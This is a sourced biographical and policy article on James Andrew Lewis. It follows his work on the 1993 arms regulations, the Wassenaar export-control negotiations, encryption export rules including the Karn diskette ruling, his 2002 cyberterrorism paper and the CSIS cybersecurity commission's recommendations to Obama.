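# James Andrew Lewis: diplomat, export control official and technology policy researcher

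## Diplomat and negotiator of the Wassenaar Arrangement, to 1996

James Andrew Lewis is an American writer on technology and foreign policy. He began his career as a diplomat at the State Department and then became an official at the Commerce Department. He later directed technology research at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy institute in Washington, and is now a distinguished fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). Much of his work, both in and after government, concerns which technologies a state should stop its companies from selling abroad and whether it can get other states to do the same.

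### Export controls and the agencies that run them

An export control is a legal requirement to get government permission, usually a license, before sending listed goods, software or technology abroad. Applications for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, are harder to judge than those for weapons, because the official has to guess what the buyer will do with a machine tool or a computer. Beck (2000), in *Reforming the Multilateral Export Control Regimes*, gives the example of Iraq, which acquired much of the technology for its weapons programs through front companies that declared commercial purposes. Even so, few applications are refused. By Beck's figures, the Commerce Department denied 329 of nearly 11,000 in 1998.

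In the United States, the State Department licenses military items on the U.S. Munitions List under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Commerce Control List gives detailed specifications for equipment, materials, software and technology, including data and know-how (Congressional Research Service, 2009).

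Many products could plausibly sit on either list. The version of the ITAR that State published in the Federal Register (1993) contains a test for deciding where they belonged. State could designate an item as a defense article if it was designed or modified specifically for a military application and had neither predominant civil uses nor a civil equivalent that performed the same way. A military item that did have such uses or such an equivalent could still go on the list if its military or intelligence value made control necessary. The buyer's intentions did not matter, so a defense article sold to a civilian customer remained a defense article. An exporter in doubt could ask State for a ruling, which State made after consulting the Defense and Commerce Departments.

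### Foreign Service postings and the 1993 arms regulations

Lewis received his PhD from the University of Chicago in 1984, according to *Dr. James A. Lewis*, a biography posted by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. His published biographies do not name the subject of the degree. As a Foreign Service officer, he worked mostly on assignments that combined diplomacy and military operations. The commission's biography lists him as a political adviser to U.S. Southern Command for Operation Just Cause, the invasion of Panama in December 1989, and to U.S. Central Command for Operation Desert Shield, the American deployment to the Persian Gulf after Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990. He also advised the U.S. Central American Task Force. *James A. Lewis*, a biography from the British defense institute RUSI, mentions "special projects" in Central America, and CEPA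 describes assignments to insurgencies there. In Asia, he took part in negotiations on military bases and in the Cambodia peace talks.

All of this is based on biographies from his employers and hosts. They are consistent, but they give no dates for his postings and little detail about what he did in them.

His work on the ITAR is better documented. When State issued the rewritten regulations on July 22, 1993, the notice listed James Andrew Lewis of the Bureau of Politico-Military Affairs as the first contact. The new regulations extended the life of a license from three years to four and introduced the civil-equivalence test. They also exempted several kinds of small transaction from licensing, including spare parts worth $500 or less and components sent abroad for assembly and return. State had published a draft for public comment in May 1992, so the rewrite took more than a year.

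CEPA credits Lewis with directing "the first substantial redrafting" of the ITAR. "First" is wrong, since the State Department's preamble dates the previous substantial revision to November 1984. "Substantial" is fair, since the department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1994) called the 1993 text a major revision. The amendment also corrected three parts of that text after some months of use. One correction removed the most significant military equipment from the new exemptions, because the department still had to notify Congress of such exports. Being listed as a contact is good evidence that Lewis was close to the work, but weaker evidence that he directed it.

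### From COCOM to Wassenaar

While the State Department was rewriting its own rules, Lewis was also helping to negotiate common rules with other governments. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies had restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc and China through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). COCOM kept three lists, covering arms, industrial equipment and atomic technologies, and no member could export a listed item to a target country unless all the others consented. Washington could therefore veto a German or French company's sale to Moscow. *Multilateral Arms Transfer Restraint*, Lewis's 2005 essay in the magazine *Arms Control Today*, describes how the allies got rid of that veto and how the United States tried to keep it. The essay is a participant's account, written about a decade after the events, and is critical of the French.

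The Gulf War of 1991 exposed another weakness of COCOM, which had never applied to Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government had bought $40 billion worth of foreign arms and built the world's fourth-largest army. After the war, inspectors found that it had also easily obtained Western industrial equipment for its weapons programs. President George H. W. Bush responded with two sets of talks.

The first brought together the five permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China. Bush proposed in May 1991 that they restrain arms sales to the Middle East, and at Britain's suggestion the plan became global. The five would follow common guidelines against sales that could destabilize a region, endanger human rights or introduce inappropriately advanced weapons. Each would also notify the others before a sale, so that they could object through diplomatic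 channels and so that no buyer could build up an arsenal unnoticed by buying a little from each. Advance notice added little burden for the United States, because American law already required the government to notify Congress, but France and China strongly resisted it. The negotiators were still making progress on principles and procedures when the United States decided in 1992 to sell F-16 fighters to Taiwan. China withdrew and the talks collapsed.

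The second set of talks, among the Group of Seven industrial democracies, dealt with civil and industrial goods. Experts worked on restricting sensitive exports to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, and their list included items terrorists might use, such as hang gliders and inflatable boats. They were nearing consensus when Bush left office in January 1993, though they had not gone as far as the five powers.

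Bill Clinton's administration was unsure whether to continue either effort until its first summit with Russia, in April 1993. The Americans complained there about Russian arms sales to Iran, particularly the sale of three Kilo-class submarines, and President Boris Yeltsin asked for an end to the COCOM restrictions on his country. Under the resulting deal, Russia would stop arming Iran and similar states, and in return the United States would lift its technology embargo and support Russian membership in a new regime that merged the two Bush initiatives. American officials assumed that the new regime would keep COCOM's procedures, including the veto.

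The Americans' allies did not share this assumption. At a meeting in July 1993, the British praised COCOM's part in winning the Cold War and recommended closing it with no replacement, and the Germans agreed. The French, who would later lead the opposition, saved the idea of a replacement by arguing that an abrupt end might leave gaps. They also warned the Americans not to ask for too much. In September, at a NATO meeting in Bonn, the United States presented a 17-page proposal that retained the COCOM procedures. The German chair went around the table, and every ally rejected it. The allies did agree that some new arms regime was worth negotiating.

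### The fight over prior review

Reaching agreement took three years, and most of the argument was about prior review, a procedure that lets other governments examine a proposed export before its approval. The United States wanted prior review and offered to limit it to a few destinations, then to "sensitive goods", and then to "very sensitive goods". The other governments refused each time. The two categories of goods remain in the Wassenaar lists, but Lewis thinks they serve little purpose without the notification procedures meant to go with them.

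The allies objected so firmly partly because many of them thought the United States could pressure them into dropping a sale but that they would never manage the reverse. Norway, for example, had tried and failed to stop the United States from passing Norwegian-made anti-tank weapons to El Salvador. Germany had refused to sell Leopard tanks to Saudi Arabia, and its foreign ministry asked whether the Americans would honor that refusal by withholding their own tanks. The Americans replied that global security commitments gave the United States a unique responsibility to transfer arms despite foreign objections. Lewis concedes that this lack of reciprocity damaged the American case.

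Russia raised the same complaint during almost two years of talks over the terms of its entry. Its negotiators asked why American sales to Israel and Saudi Arabia were not destabilizing if sales to Iran were, and they tried several times to link the two sets of sales.

China divided the allies more than any other issue. Europeans saw a large market and no military threat to themselves, and several governments thought China should be a member. Even states that supported the American position said bluntly that they would not restrict commercial trade with China. Chancellor Helmut Kohl of Germany led a big trade mission there in the middle of the negotiations. The United States tolerated Russian arms sales to China in exchange for an end to Russian sales to Iran.

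Then the United States agreed to move the arms discussions from the full negotiation of more than twenty countries to a group of six large producers: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Russia. This pleased Germany and Italy, which the five-power talks had left out. Lewis considers the move the fatal mistake, because it separated the Americans from Norway, the Netherlands and Japan, their strongest supporters, and left them facing France, Germany and Russia, which together blocked agreement.

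An official account from the time suggests that last judgment is too strong. In *The Wassenaar Arrangement* (Davis 1996), a speech she gave as under secretary of state for arms control, Lynn Davis acknowledged that the United States was alone in supporting prior notification. Lewis himself lists Norway among the countries that proposed a looser regime without prior notification. Friendly countries outside the small group might have helped the United States win something milder, such as consultations on sensitive sales, but they could hardly have secured prior review. In January 1996 Davis still hoped the six would agree on timely notice of major weapons shipments.

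### What the members agreed

COCOM closed on March 31, 1994, with nothing ready to replace it. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Wassenaar Arrangement*, countries agreed on its successor on December 18, 1995, in Wassenaar, a suburb of The Hague, and adopted the founding document on July 12, 1996.

Members promise to control the same lists of arms and dual-use goods, but each decides for itself what to export, which diplomats call national discretion. No member can veto another's exports, but members do report to one another. *State Dept.'s Holum on Multilateral Export Controls* (2000), published by the State Department, describes this reporting in detail. Twice a year members disclose their deliveries to non-members of seven kinds of major weapon, such as tanks, warships and combat aircraft. They report refusals to export ordinary dual-use goods in aggregate, and refusals for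 goods on the sensitive list individually, within 30 to 60 days. A member may still sell what another has refused, though it must tell the others if the item is on the sensitive list. Members receive nearly all of this information after the decisions it might have influenced.

Washington did achieve one of its main aims. Every founding member had a national policy against supplying arms, or sensitive technology for military use, to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, and Russia had promised to wind down its arms sales to Iran and sign no new contracts. But the veto was gone for good, and John Holum, the State Department's senior arms control adviser, told a Senate committee in April 2000 that the allies "simply would not agree to it". A trade-press headline about the BIS chief's wish to limit participation, listed in CSIS's *James Andrew Lewis*, suggests that the American commitment was itself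 in question by March 2026.

It is hard to establish how much of this was Lewis's doing. The safest description of his role is "a negotiator", which the note at the end of his 2005 essay uses for both the five-power talks of 1991–1993 and the Wassenaar talks of 1993–1996. The CSIS biography says he helped create the arrangement. CEPA makes the strongest claim, that he "co-drafted the text", which no other biography repeats. Several biographies, including the U.S. Naval Academy's *Dr. James Lewis, Distinguished Visiting Professor of Cyber Studies* and the Vail Symposium's *James Andrew Lewis*, add that he led the American delegation to the Wassenaar Experts Group on advanced civil and military technologies. That was a technical post, separate from leadership of the negotiation. The biographies don't date it, so he may have held it partly during his next job, at the Commerce Department, where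 he worked on encryption exports.

### Can restraint work without a common foreign policy?

Lewis wrote the 2005 essay because the European Union was considering lifting its arms embargo on China. Many Americans wanted a stronger transatlantic agreement to prevent European arms sales to China, and Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, had proposed an arms trade treaty. Lewis thought such sales would be "a callous mistake" but doubted that a new agreement would stop them. He argued that guidelines and procedures restrain exports only when members already want roughly the same things from the countries they sell to. COCOM had worked because of the Soviet Union, and it had misled American officials into thinking that NATO members agreed about much else.

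Lewis himself addresses an obvious difficulty with his thesis. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the Nuclear Suppliers Group also leave export decisions to each member, yet he considers both sturdier than Wassenaar. Beck notes that their memberships are virtually identical to Wassenaar's, so the same governments, with the same quarrels over Iran and China, do better when the subject is missiles or reactors. Lewis's explanation is that exports for weapons of mass destruction are almost impossible to justify, whereas conventional arms sales are routine and every seller can cite the UN Charter's right of self-defense as a respectable reason. This is plausible, but it narrows his thesis, because it means that states need to agree about the particular goods, rather than share a foreign policy, to restrain exports.

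A case from the nuclear group fits the narrower version well. In January 2001 Russia shipped nuclear fuel to India. Beck and Gahlaut, in *Creating a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, report that 32 of the group's 34 members considered the shipments inconsistent with Russia's commitments but could only urge Moscow to stop. The group was one of the stronger regimes, yet it did not restrain a member whose interests diverged from the others'.

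Beck and Gahlaut, researchers at the University of Georgia, instead concluded from cases like this one that the rules had to be tighter because members disagreed about threats. Writing as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, they proposed merging the four existing regimes into one, with majority voting on membership and violations. Exports to buyers on a "sensitive" list would need the approval of two-thirds of the members. Beck had similarly argued in 2000 that informal rules are enough only for states that think alike, and that others need firm rules, above all a "no undercut" rule that forbids one member to sell what another has refused. He suggested that if France and Russia kept blocking such changes in Wassenaar, the other members could consider starting something new without them.

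The Wassenaar record is strong evidence against the voting proposal, because governments that refused to let their partners review a sale in advance would not let a majority forbid it. Beck and Gahlaut cited the European Union's common dual-use rules as proof that political will could overcome this resistance. But they also noted that each EU country still made its own export decisions, and Lewis expected that arrangement to let technology through to China.

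These governments could accept a no-undercut rule, since the MTCR and the nuclear group already had one and Wassenaar itself ended up with a much weakened version. Lewis faults the Europeans for leaving the rule out of their counterproposals. Yet by his own account the United States spent the negotiation pursuing successive forms of prior review, and told Germany that it would not be bound by a German refusal to sell tanks, as a no-undercut rule would have required. The talks of 1993–1996 are good evidence that the allies would not restore an American veto, but much weaker evidence of what they might have accepted from a United States willing to follow the same rule.

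## Commerce Department official, 1996 to about 2001

Lewis probably moved from the State Department to the Commerce Department in 1996 or 1997, as the Wassenaar talks were ending. The earliest dated record of him there is a letter of August 22, 1997, which he signed as director of the Office of Strategic Trade and Foreign Policy Controls in the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA, now BIS). He was still a director there in January 2000. He probably left government in 2000 or 2001, since the earliest report that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission lists him as publishing after he joined CSIS is from 2001.

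At Commerce he worked on encryption, high-performance computers, satellites and semiconductors. He could seldom make important decisions alone. A 1995 executive order made Commerce send every license application to the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency for review, according to *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC*, a chapter of the House Select Committee's 1999 report on technology transfer to China.

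### How encryption came to Commerce

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. On a computer the key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the work for an intruder who tries every possible key. American rules had long treated nearly all encryption as a munition. Exporters needed a State Department license that named the product and the customer, and getting one could take months. The law on military exports did not consider whether foreign competitors sold the same thing. In 1992 the government agreed to approve certain products quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month, according to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005).

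The government wanted these controls mainly to protect its eavesdropping. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, and government lawyers argued in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Defendants' Second Motion* that strong encryption would help hostile governments, terrorists and drug smugglers hide from it. Diffie and Landau add that even weak encryption hinders the agency once it is common, because interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select messages for recording. The controls also weakened security inside the United States. Computer companies made more than half their sales abroad, and few thought it worth building a stronger version for Americans alone. Grimmett (2001), in *Encryption Export Controls*, records the companies' complaint that foreign firms were selling strong encryption anyway.

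President Clinton transferred control of most encryption exports to Commerce with Executive Order 13026 of November 15, 1996, and the department published its rules on December 30. Clinton excluded encryption from two Commerce provisions that would have helped industry. One exempts software that is already public, and the other allows for foreign availability, meaning that buyers can get a comparable product elsewhere. State's licensing staff moved to Commerce along with the work, and Diffie and Landau recall a general suspicion that little of substance would change. The administration also offered to let companies export 56-bit products fairly freely for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, a system in which someone other than the user can obtain a spare key.

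### The Karn diskette

Philip Karn, an engineer in San Diego, had been testing the rules for more than three years when his case reached Lewis. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of 14 cryptographic programs. Source code is the text of a program that people write and read, which software called a compiler turns into instructions a machine can run. State replied that the book was in the public domain and outside its control. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and State ruled that it was a munition.

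Karn sued in September 1995, lost in March 1996 and appealed. After the transfer to Commerce, the appeals court sent the case back so that the lower court could consider the new rules. In July 1997 his lawyers asked BXA to make its own ruling.

In his reply, published under the letterhead of the Bureau of Export Administration (1997), Lewis placed the diskette under entry 5D002 of the Commerce Control List, which covered encryption software. Karn would need a license to export it to any country except Canada. His lawyers had argued that the same information was already on sale worldwide in print. Lewis answered that the regulations exempted printed code but covered electronic code, and that a user could easily compile the code on the diskette and build it into other software. The lawyers had also pointed out that the code was on the Internet. Lewis replied that the exemption for public software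 did not apply, because the President had told Commerce to regulate encryption software for its "functional capacity", meaning what it could do, regardless of any information it might also convey.

Foreign availability did not help Karn either, because the President had determined that encryption exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the government could not argue the facts in public or in court without exposing classified information. Lewis added that if Karn wanted a license, he would have to apply separately.

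BXA left three of the 14 programs, MD5, N-HASH and SHS, uncontrolled and put them in EAR99, the residual category for goods that rarely need a license. They are hash functions, which compute a short fingerprint of a file so that a recipient can detect tampering, and they do not hide the file's contents. A blank diskette was also EAR99, according to the classification form that Young (1997), a division director at BXA, completed for the case. But one controlled program was enough to put the whole diskette under 5D002.

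Karn (1997), in *updated web pages in my case*, told a mailing list that BXA had "just parroted" the executive order. He was mostly right, since nearly all of Lewis's reasons came from the order or its implementing regulations. Because the ruling was also a step in a lawsuit, government lawyers may have drafted much of it. The letter is good evidence of how Lewis applied the policy, but not of what he thought of it.

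In *Amended Complaint*, Karn tried to show that the book and the diskette were practically the same. A person with a scanner could produce a working program in about four hours from 18 printed pages of code for triple DES, a strengthened version of the American encryption standard. The controlled programs included Enigma, the German cipher the Allies broke in the Second World War, and FEAL-8, which a cryptographer had broken in 1989. A stronger one, IDEA, was Swiss and already available on foreign sites. Karn also alleged that Commerce had licensed someone else to post two of the same algorithms on a website. He argued that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, so requiring him to get a license first was an unconstitutional prior restraint on speech, a form of censorship before publication.

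In its brief, the government noted that Karn was an expert and that he had to find and correct errors five times before his scanned code would run. It accepted that others could overcome the same obstacles. This was probably enough to show that the rule had a rational basis, which was all the government believed it had to prove. But the distinction between paper and disk was a weak way to keep code from a foreign intelligence service, because one person abroad could defeat it with a few hours' work.

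The policy makes more sense as a restraint on American companies. William Reinsch, the under secretary in charge of BXA, came close to this argument when he rejected Karn's appeal on November 17, 1997. He wrote that, whatever was on sale abroad, licensing was still needed to prevent unrestricted exports by "reliable providers and developers in the United States" (U.S. Department of Commerce, 1997). He also observed that Karn did not dispute that the rules covered his diskette. Karn objected to the rules themselves, which an administrative appeal could not change.

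Karn had meanwhile applied for a license to export the code to nearly every country. Three days after Reinsch's decision, Sefcik (1997), who ran BXA's encryption division, told Karn that the bureau intended to refuse. She offered to reconsider if he named specific users, uses and countries, which was hard to do because he wanted to put the code on a public website.

### The reversal of 1999 and 2000

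Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program online, challenged BXA's encryption rules in another court. On August 25, 1997, three days after Lewis signed his letter, Judge Patel of the federal court in northern California held that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Bernstein won again on appeal in 1999, but the appeals court withdrew its opinion for a rehearing that never took place, and the rules stayed in force throughout. According to Grimmett, rulings elsewhere depended mostly on whether the judge saw source code as expression or as a working device.

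The administration was already loosening its export controls on encryption. In September 1998 it freed most 56-bit products and relaxed its demands for key recovery. That December it persuaded the Wassenaar members to free mass-market encryption with keys of up to 64 bits and to control stronger products. On September 16, 1999, Vice President Al Gore announced that key length would largely cease to matter. Three principles would replace it: a technical review of each product before sale, simpler reporting after export, and a government check on sales of strong encryption to foreign governments.

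The resulting rule took effect on January 14, 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Public Comments on Encryption Rule* (2000) reprints its text, which lists Lewis as the contact for information. American companies could now sell encryption of any strength to private individuals and businesses almost anywhere. They could also sell "retail" products, meaning widely available ones that needed little support from the supplier, to foreign governments. Public source code that others could build on without paying a fee needed no review. Exporters only had to send BXA a copy or the web address, which they could do by email. For published code like Karn's, exporting on disk instead of paper now required only that email.

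Most other products still needed a technical review, although a company could ship to private customers after 30 days if BXA did not object. Companies needed a license to sell non-retail products to governments, or to let an Internet provider use them for services specific to a government. Some companies still had to report their exports afterward. The restrictions on Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not change.

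Diffie and Landau call the change a capitulation and offer several explanations. The Internet had created a demand for encryption that the government could not ignore. Open-source software, written by volunteers in many countries, had no single manufacturer for export officials to regulate. The armed forces wanted to buy ordinary commercial software, which would be secure enough only if companies could also sell the secure version abroad. The government feared that the Supreme Court would side with Bernstein. The intelligence agencies had also lost some enthusiasm for the controls, because officials increasingly justified them by the needs of the police, who wanted court-ordered access to individual suspects' messages rather than bulk access to foreign communications.

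Diffie and Landau emphasize the role of Congress, where a bill to free encryption exports had passed five House committees and was heading for a vote. By changing the regulations itself, the administration avoided a law that would have removed its control over the decision. The timing supports this account, but Grimmett notes that the Armed Services and Intelligence Committees had approved much more restrictive versions of the bill. Diffie and Landau also worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that filed comments on the new rule, and "capitulation" is the industry's word for the change. Their own analysis shows that the intelligence agencies kept something valuable, because the rule excluded products designed to protect national communications networks, the NSA's main targets, from the freely exportable retail category.

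According to the commission's biography, Lewis was responsible for the 1999 and 2000 encryption regulations. As with the arms regulations of 1993, he was at least close to the drafting. The White House decided to change course, and Commerce widened the rule after industry and privacy groups criticized a draft in late 1999. Lewis's part was probably to turn the political decision into definitions and procedures that exporters could follow. The European Union freed most encryption trade with its close partners in June 2000, and the administration matched it in July, as BXA had indicated in January that it would.

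### Satellites, computers and the Cox Committee

The loosening of encryption rules was part of a wider relaxation of export controls. According to the House Select Committee, looser rules on computers, semiconductors, chip-making equipment and telecommunications had reduced Commerce's licensing activity by more than 55 percent since 1993. By the time Lewis was at BXA, however, Congress was resisting the relaxation, mainly over China.

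The worst quarrel was over American companies' use of Chinese rockets to launch communications satellites. Critics feared that the engineers who helped with the launches were also helping China improve its missiles. Presidents Bush and Clinton had moved the licensing of these satellites from the State Department to Commerce in stages, in 1992 and 1996. The Congressional Research Service's *China* records that Congress voted in 1998 to move it back, effective March 15, 1999. The quarrel reflected a contest for control between the two departments and another contest between congressional Republicans and the Clinton administration.

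Lewis's role in satellite policy is unclear. The commission's biography mentions "numerous regulations" on satellites and high-performance computing, and the Vail Symposium adds that he worked on presidential policy for commercial remote sensing, the sale of images of Earth taken from space. Neither gives dates or details. The evidence on semiconductors is even weaker. CSIS lists them among the exports to China for which he developed policy, but the list also includes 5G, a technology of the 2010s, so it covers more than his time at Commerce.

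His work on computers is better documented, because the House committee's staff interviewed him on October 30, 1998. Export officials then measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Lewis told the staff that Wassenaar members had agreed to control machines of 2,000 MTOPS and above. He said that at a recent meeting on the control lists, only the United States had opposed raising the threshold to 4,000. The Clinton administration had loosened its own computer controls in 1996, but Congress had since imposed new restrictions on sales to China and other countries that posed a risk of diversion. Lewis also said that the Wassenaar list differed little from COCOM's 1993 list, and that getting members to apply it consistently remained a challenge.

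The committee is usually called the Cox Committee, after its chairman, Representative Christopher Cox of California. It approved a classified report in December 1998 and released an 871-page public version on May 25, 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999). The members unanimously concluded that China's technology acquisitions over the previous 20 years had harmed American security. Uncomfortably for BXA, they also found that the government had no effective way to verify that China was not diverting computers bought for commercial purposes to military use, according to findings reprinted by CBS News. The National Journal reported in January 1999 that technology lobbyists were already worried the report would bring tighter controls.

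According to the notes to the House Select Committee's report, its staff interviewed Lewis as one of several Commerce officials, including Reinsch and Roger Majak, the assistant secretary for export administration. John Sopko, a Commerce lawyer, answered the committee's request for records on which department had jurisdiction over certain goods. Some accounts of Lewis's career describe him as the department's lead in its dealings with the committee, but the notes support only a smaller role. The Vail Symposium describes him as the department's lead on national security and espionage concerns in high-technology trade with China. That job would have made him an obvious person for the committee to question, but it is different from managing the department's response to the investigation.

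## CSIS, the cybersecurity commission and the UN expert groups, about 2001 to 2021

Lewis joined CSIS in about 2001. CSIS (2023) dates his directorship of its Technology and Public Policy Program from 2002. A bookseller's entry for CSIS's *Technology and Security in the Twenty-First Century* (2001), a June 2001 book on military export controls, lists him as director, but the note about him may have been written after the book. In February 2003 he was both a senior fellow and the program's director, according to Washington Technology's *Survival Guide* (2003).

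The program kept its name until at least May 2009. It had become the Strategic Technologies Program, and Lewis was still a senior fellow, by the time Defense Daily published *Cybersecurity Task Force To Advise Next Administration*, an article about a group that CSIS says it convened in 2014. He was a senior vice president by 2017.

### "Weapons of mass annoyance"

In December 2002, when American officials were worried that Al Qaeda might attack through the Internet, Lewis argued in *Assessing the Risks of Cyber Terrorism, Cyber War and Other Cyber Threats* that the danger was overstated (Lewis, 2002). He wrote that many computer networks were easy to break into, but that this did not make the power, water and transport systems using them easy to shut down. He told Government Computer News that he had spent about a year looking for cases in which hackers had shut down critical infrastructure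 and had found none.

His first argument came from the history of bombing. Air power theorists after the First World War had predicted that attacks on infrastructure would paralyze a country. Yet German industrial production rose for two years under Allied bombing, and the American survey of the campaign found that no single attack permanently put an indispensable industry out of action. A cyber attack is usually a single attack, because the victim closes the hole the intruder used, and it seldom breaks anything.

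He then compared cyber attacks with ordinary breakdowns. The United States had more than 3,000 electricity providers using different control technologies, and 54,064 separate water systems. Storms and faults delayed or canceled 15,000 to 20,000 flights in a normal month. Falling trees had caused many power failures, while hackers had caused none. He argued that an attack that did no more damage than these routine failures would not threaten national security, although it might make a bombing worse, for example by cutting off water to firefighters. Terrorists also wanted fear and visible destruction, and explosives were better for that.

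In *james lewis*, a February 2003 interview for public television, Frontline raised the obvious objection that nobody had flown airliners into American skyscrapers before September 11 either. Lewis answered that Islamist groups had repeatedly planned such attacks in the 1990s, whereas the many cyber attacks on record had achieved nothing. That record was a reasonable basis for judging Al Qaeda, but a poor guide to what a well-funded government might do once it had a reason to attack.

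The paper has proved accurate about terrorism but less accurate about states. Lewis had warned that infrastructure would become more vulnerable as its control systems moved onto Internet technology. By 2010 malicious software called Stuxnet had physically damaged Iranian nuclear facilities. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, though only for some hours, roughly what he had predicted for an attack on a power grid. The NotPetya malware of 2017, which the American government attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused damage that the White House estimated at $10 billion. Lewis had thought that the risk of discovery would deter governments from such attacks.

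He was also right to say that observers underrated espionage and crime, though crime is hard to measure. In 2002 he doubted estimates that put losses from the Love Bug virus at $3 billion to $15 billion. He pointed out that a customer who cannot reach one online bookseller may buy from another, so a company's loss is not necessarily a loss to the economy.

CSIS later produced its own worldwide estimates of the cost of cybercrime with McAfee, which sells security software. The first, in 2013, ranged from $300 billion to $1 trillion a year. Later estimates were $375 billion to $575 billion in 2014, $445 billion to $600 billion in 2018 and about $945 billion in 2020. For the 2014 figure, the researchers collected published data on 51 countries and extrapolated to the rest of the world. The data were thin because many governments did not count these crimes and many companies hid them. The value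 of a stolen design was also hard to estimate because it depends on whether the thief can use it. Critics said that McAfee profits from alarm about cybercrime. The figures are useful as orders of magnitude, but they cannot show how much of the rise came from more crime and how much from better reporting.

### The Commission on Cybersecurity for the 44th Presidency

In 2007 intruders broke into computers at several federal departments. The Commerce Department had to take BIS, Lewis's old bureau, offline for several months. That July Lewis asked whether CSIS should organize experts to advise the next president, according to *Cybersecurity Suggestions for the new Administration*, an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. Aides to two members of Congress helped him recruit those members, and CSIS set up the commission in August.

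Jim Langevin, a Democrat, and Michael McCaul, a Republican, led the House subcommittee that dealt with cybersecurity. They became cochairs of the commission with Scott Charney of Microsoft and Harry Raduege, a retired Air Force general. Nextgov's *New commission will advise next president on cybersecurity* (2007) had named Bobby Inman, a retired admiral, to the position that Raduege later took.

The final report, CSIS's *Securing Cyberspace for the 44th Presidency* (2008), lists 37 other members. Many worked for technology and telecommunications companies, including Oracle, Cisco, IBM, AT&T and Verizon. Others were lawyers, academics and former officials. Fourteen people from Congress and federal agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), took part ex officio. The commission met formally four times and held more than 30 briefings.

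Lewis was project director, the title used in the commission's report. *James Lewis*, a short World Economic Forum biography, calls him the commission's executive director. The report names no individual author. Lewis probably wrote much of it, but the members argued over its contents, especially whether DHS should keep any role in cybersecurity.

The commission described cybersecurity as a strategic issue "on par with weapons of mass destruction and global jihad". Five years earlier, on *Frontline*, Lewis had called comparisons between cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction "a gross inflation". The two positions are closer than they sound, because the commission was mainly worried about espionage. It thought the government had prepared for opened floodgates and crashing airplanes while foreign intelligence services copied military technology and company secrets. But the commission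 used much more alarming language than Lewis, and it also expected any future war to include attacks on infrastructure, which he had played down in 2002.

### What the commission recommended

The report made 25 recommendations. The first was that the president declare cyberspace a vital national asset that the United States would protect by every means available. The second was to create a national strategy covering diplomacy, military doctrine, economic policy, intelligence and law enforcement.

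To run the strategy, the commission wanted an assistant to the president for cyberspace, supported by a new directorate in the National Security Council and a National Office for Cyberspace with 10 to 20 staff. The office would review agencies' cybersecurity budgets before they went to the White House budget office. The commission considered putting an existing agency in charge but rejected each candidate. DHS was not equipped for a conflict with foreign militaries and intelligence services. Choosing the Defense Department might look like militarizing cyberspace, and choosing the intelligence agencies would raise constitutional problems at home.

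The most contentious proposal was regulation. Earlier policy had relied on companies to protect themselves voluntarily, but the commission thought markets would never supply enough security to stop a foreign intelligence service. The new office would therefore set standards with the existing regulators, which would apply them to critical industries. Energy, finance and communications companies and government services would have to verify the identity of people and devices using their critical systems. Consumers could choose whether to use strong credentials, and new rules would stop businesses from requiring them for everything online.

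Deterrence was harder, as the 2007 attacks on Estonia had shown. The attackers disrupted Estonian networks through hijacked computers in many countries, including the United States, so a counterstrike would have hit the computers' innocent owners and perhaps missed the attackers. The commission recommended making networks resilient enough that an attack would achieve little. It also wanted the government to publish more of its military doctrine, because a threat cannot deter attackers who don't know about it. A footnote compared American policy to the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which the Soviets build without telling anyone.

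The chapter on diplomacy reflects Lewis's earlier career most clearly. The commission modeled its approach on the campaign against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It proposed a group of like-minded countries patterned on the Missile Technology Control Regime or on the Financial Action Task Force, whose members follow common rules against money laundering. It had little faith in a UN treaty because many signatories would break it, the UN could not enforce it, and some of its keenest supporters sheltered cybercriminals. This matches Lewis's 2005 argument that rules work among states that already want similar things. But the commission also suggested a wider forum, including Russia and China, for whatever limited agreement was possible.

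### What Obama adopted

On May 29, 2009, President Barack Obama announced the results of a 60-day review of cybersecurity policy. He thanked the CSIS commission by name in the speech, which Black Enterprise's *Obama on the Record* reprints. His measures closely followed many of the commission's recommendations, according to Washington Technology's *Obama to appoint cybersecurity coordinator, update national cybersecurity policy* (2009). Lewis told the magazine that the most important part was Obama's statement that cybersecurity affected the country's strategic assets, which was the commission's first recommendation.

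Obama also created the post of White House cybersecurity coordinator, but at a lower rank than the commission had wanted. As a candidate he had promised an adviser who would report directly to him, and Baldor (2009) noted in *PROMISES, PROMISES* that the new post fell short of this. Obama took seven months to fill the post and chose Howard Schmidt, who had been a senior adviser to the commission.

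Schmidt led a new cybersecurity directorate on the national security staff, another of the commission's ideas. By July 2010 the administration had also told agencies to monitor their networks continuously instead of filing paper reports, started a cybersecurity education program and drafted a plan for online credentials, according to the White House's *Cybersecurity Progress after President Obama's Address* (2010). The credentials were voluntary, even for the critical industries where the commission had wanted to require them.

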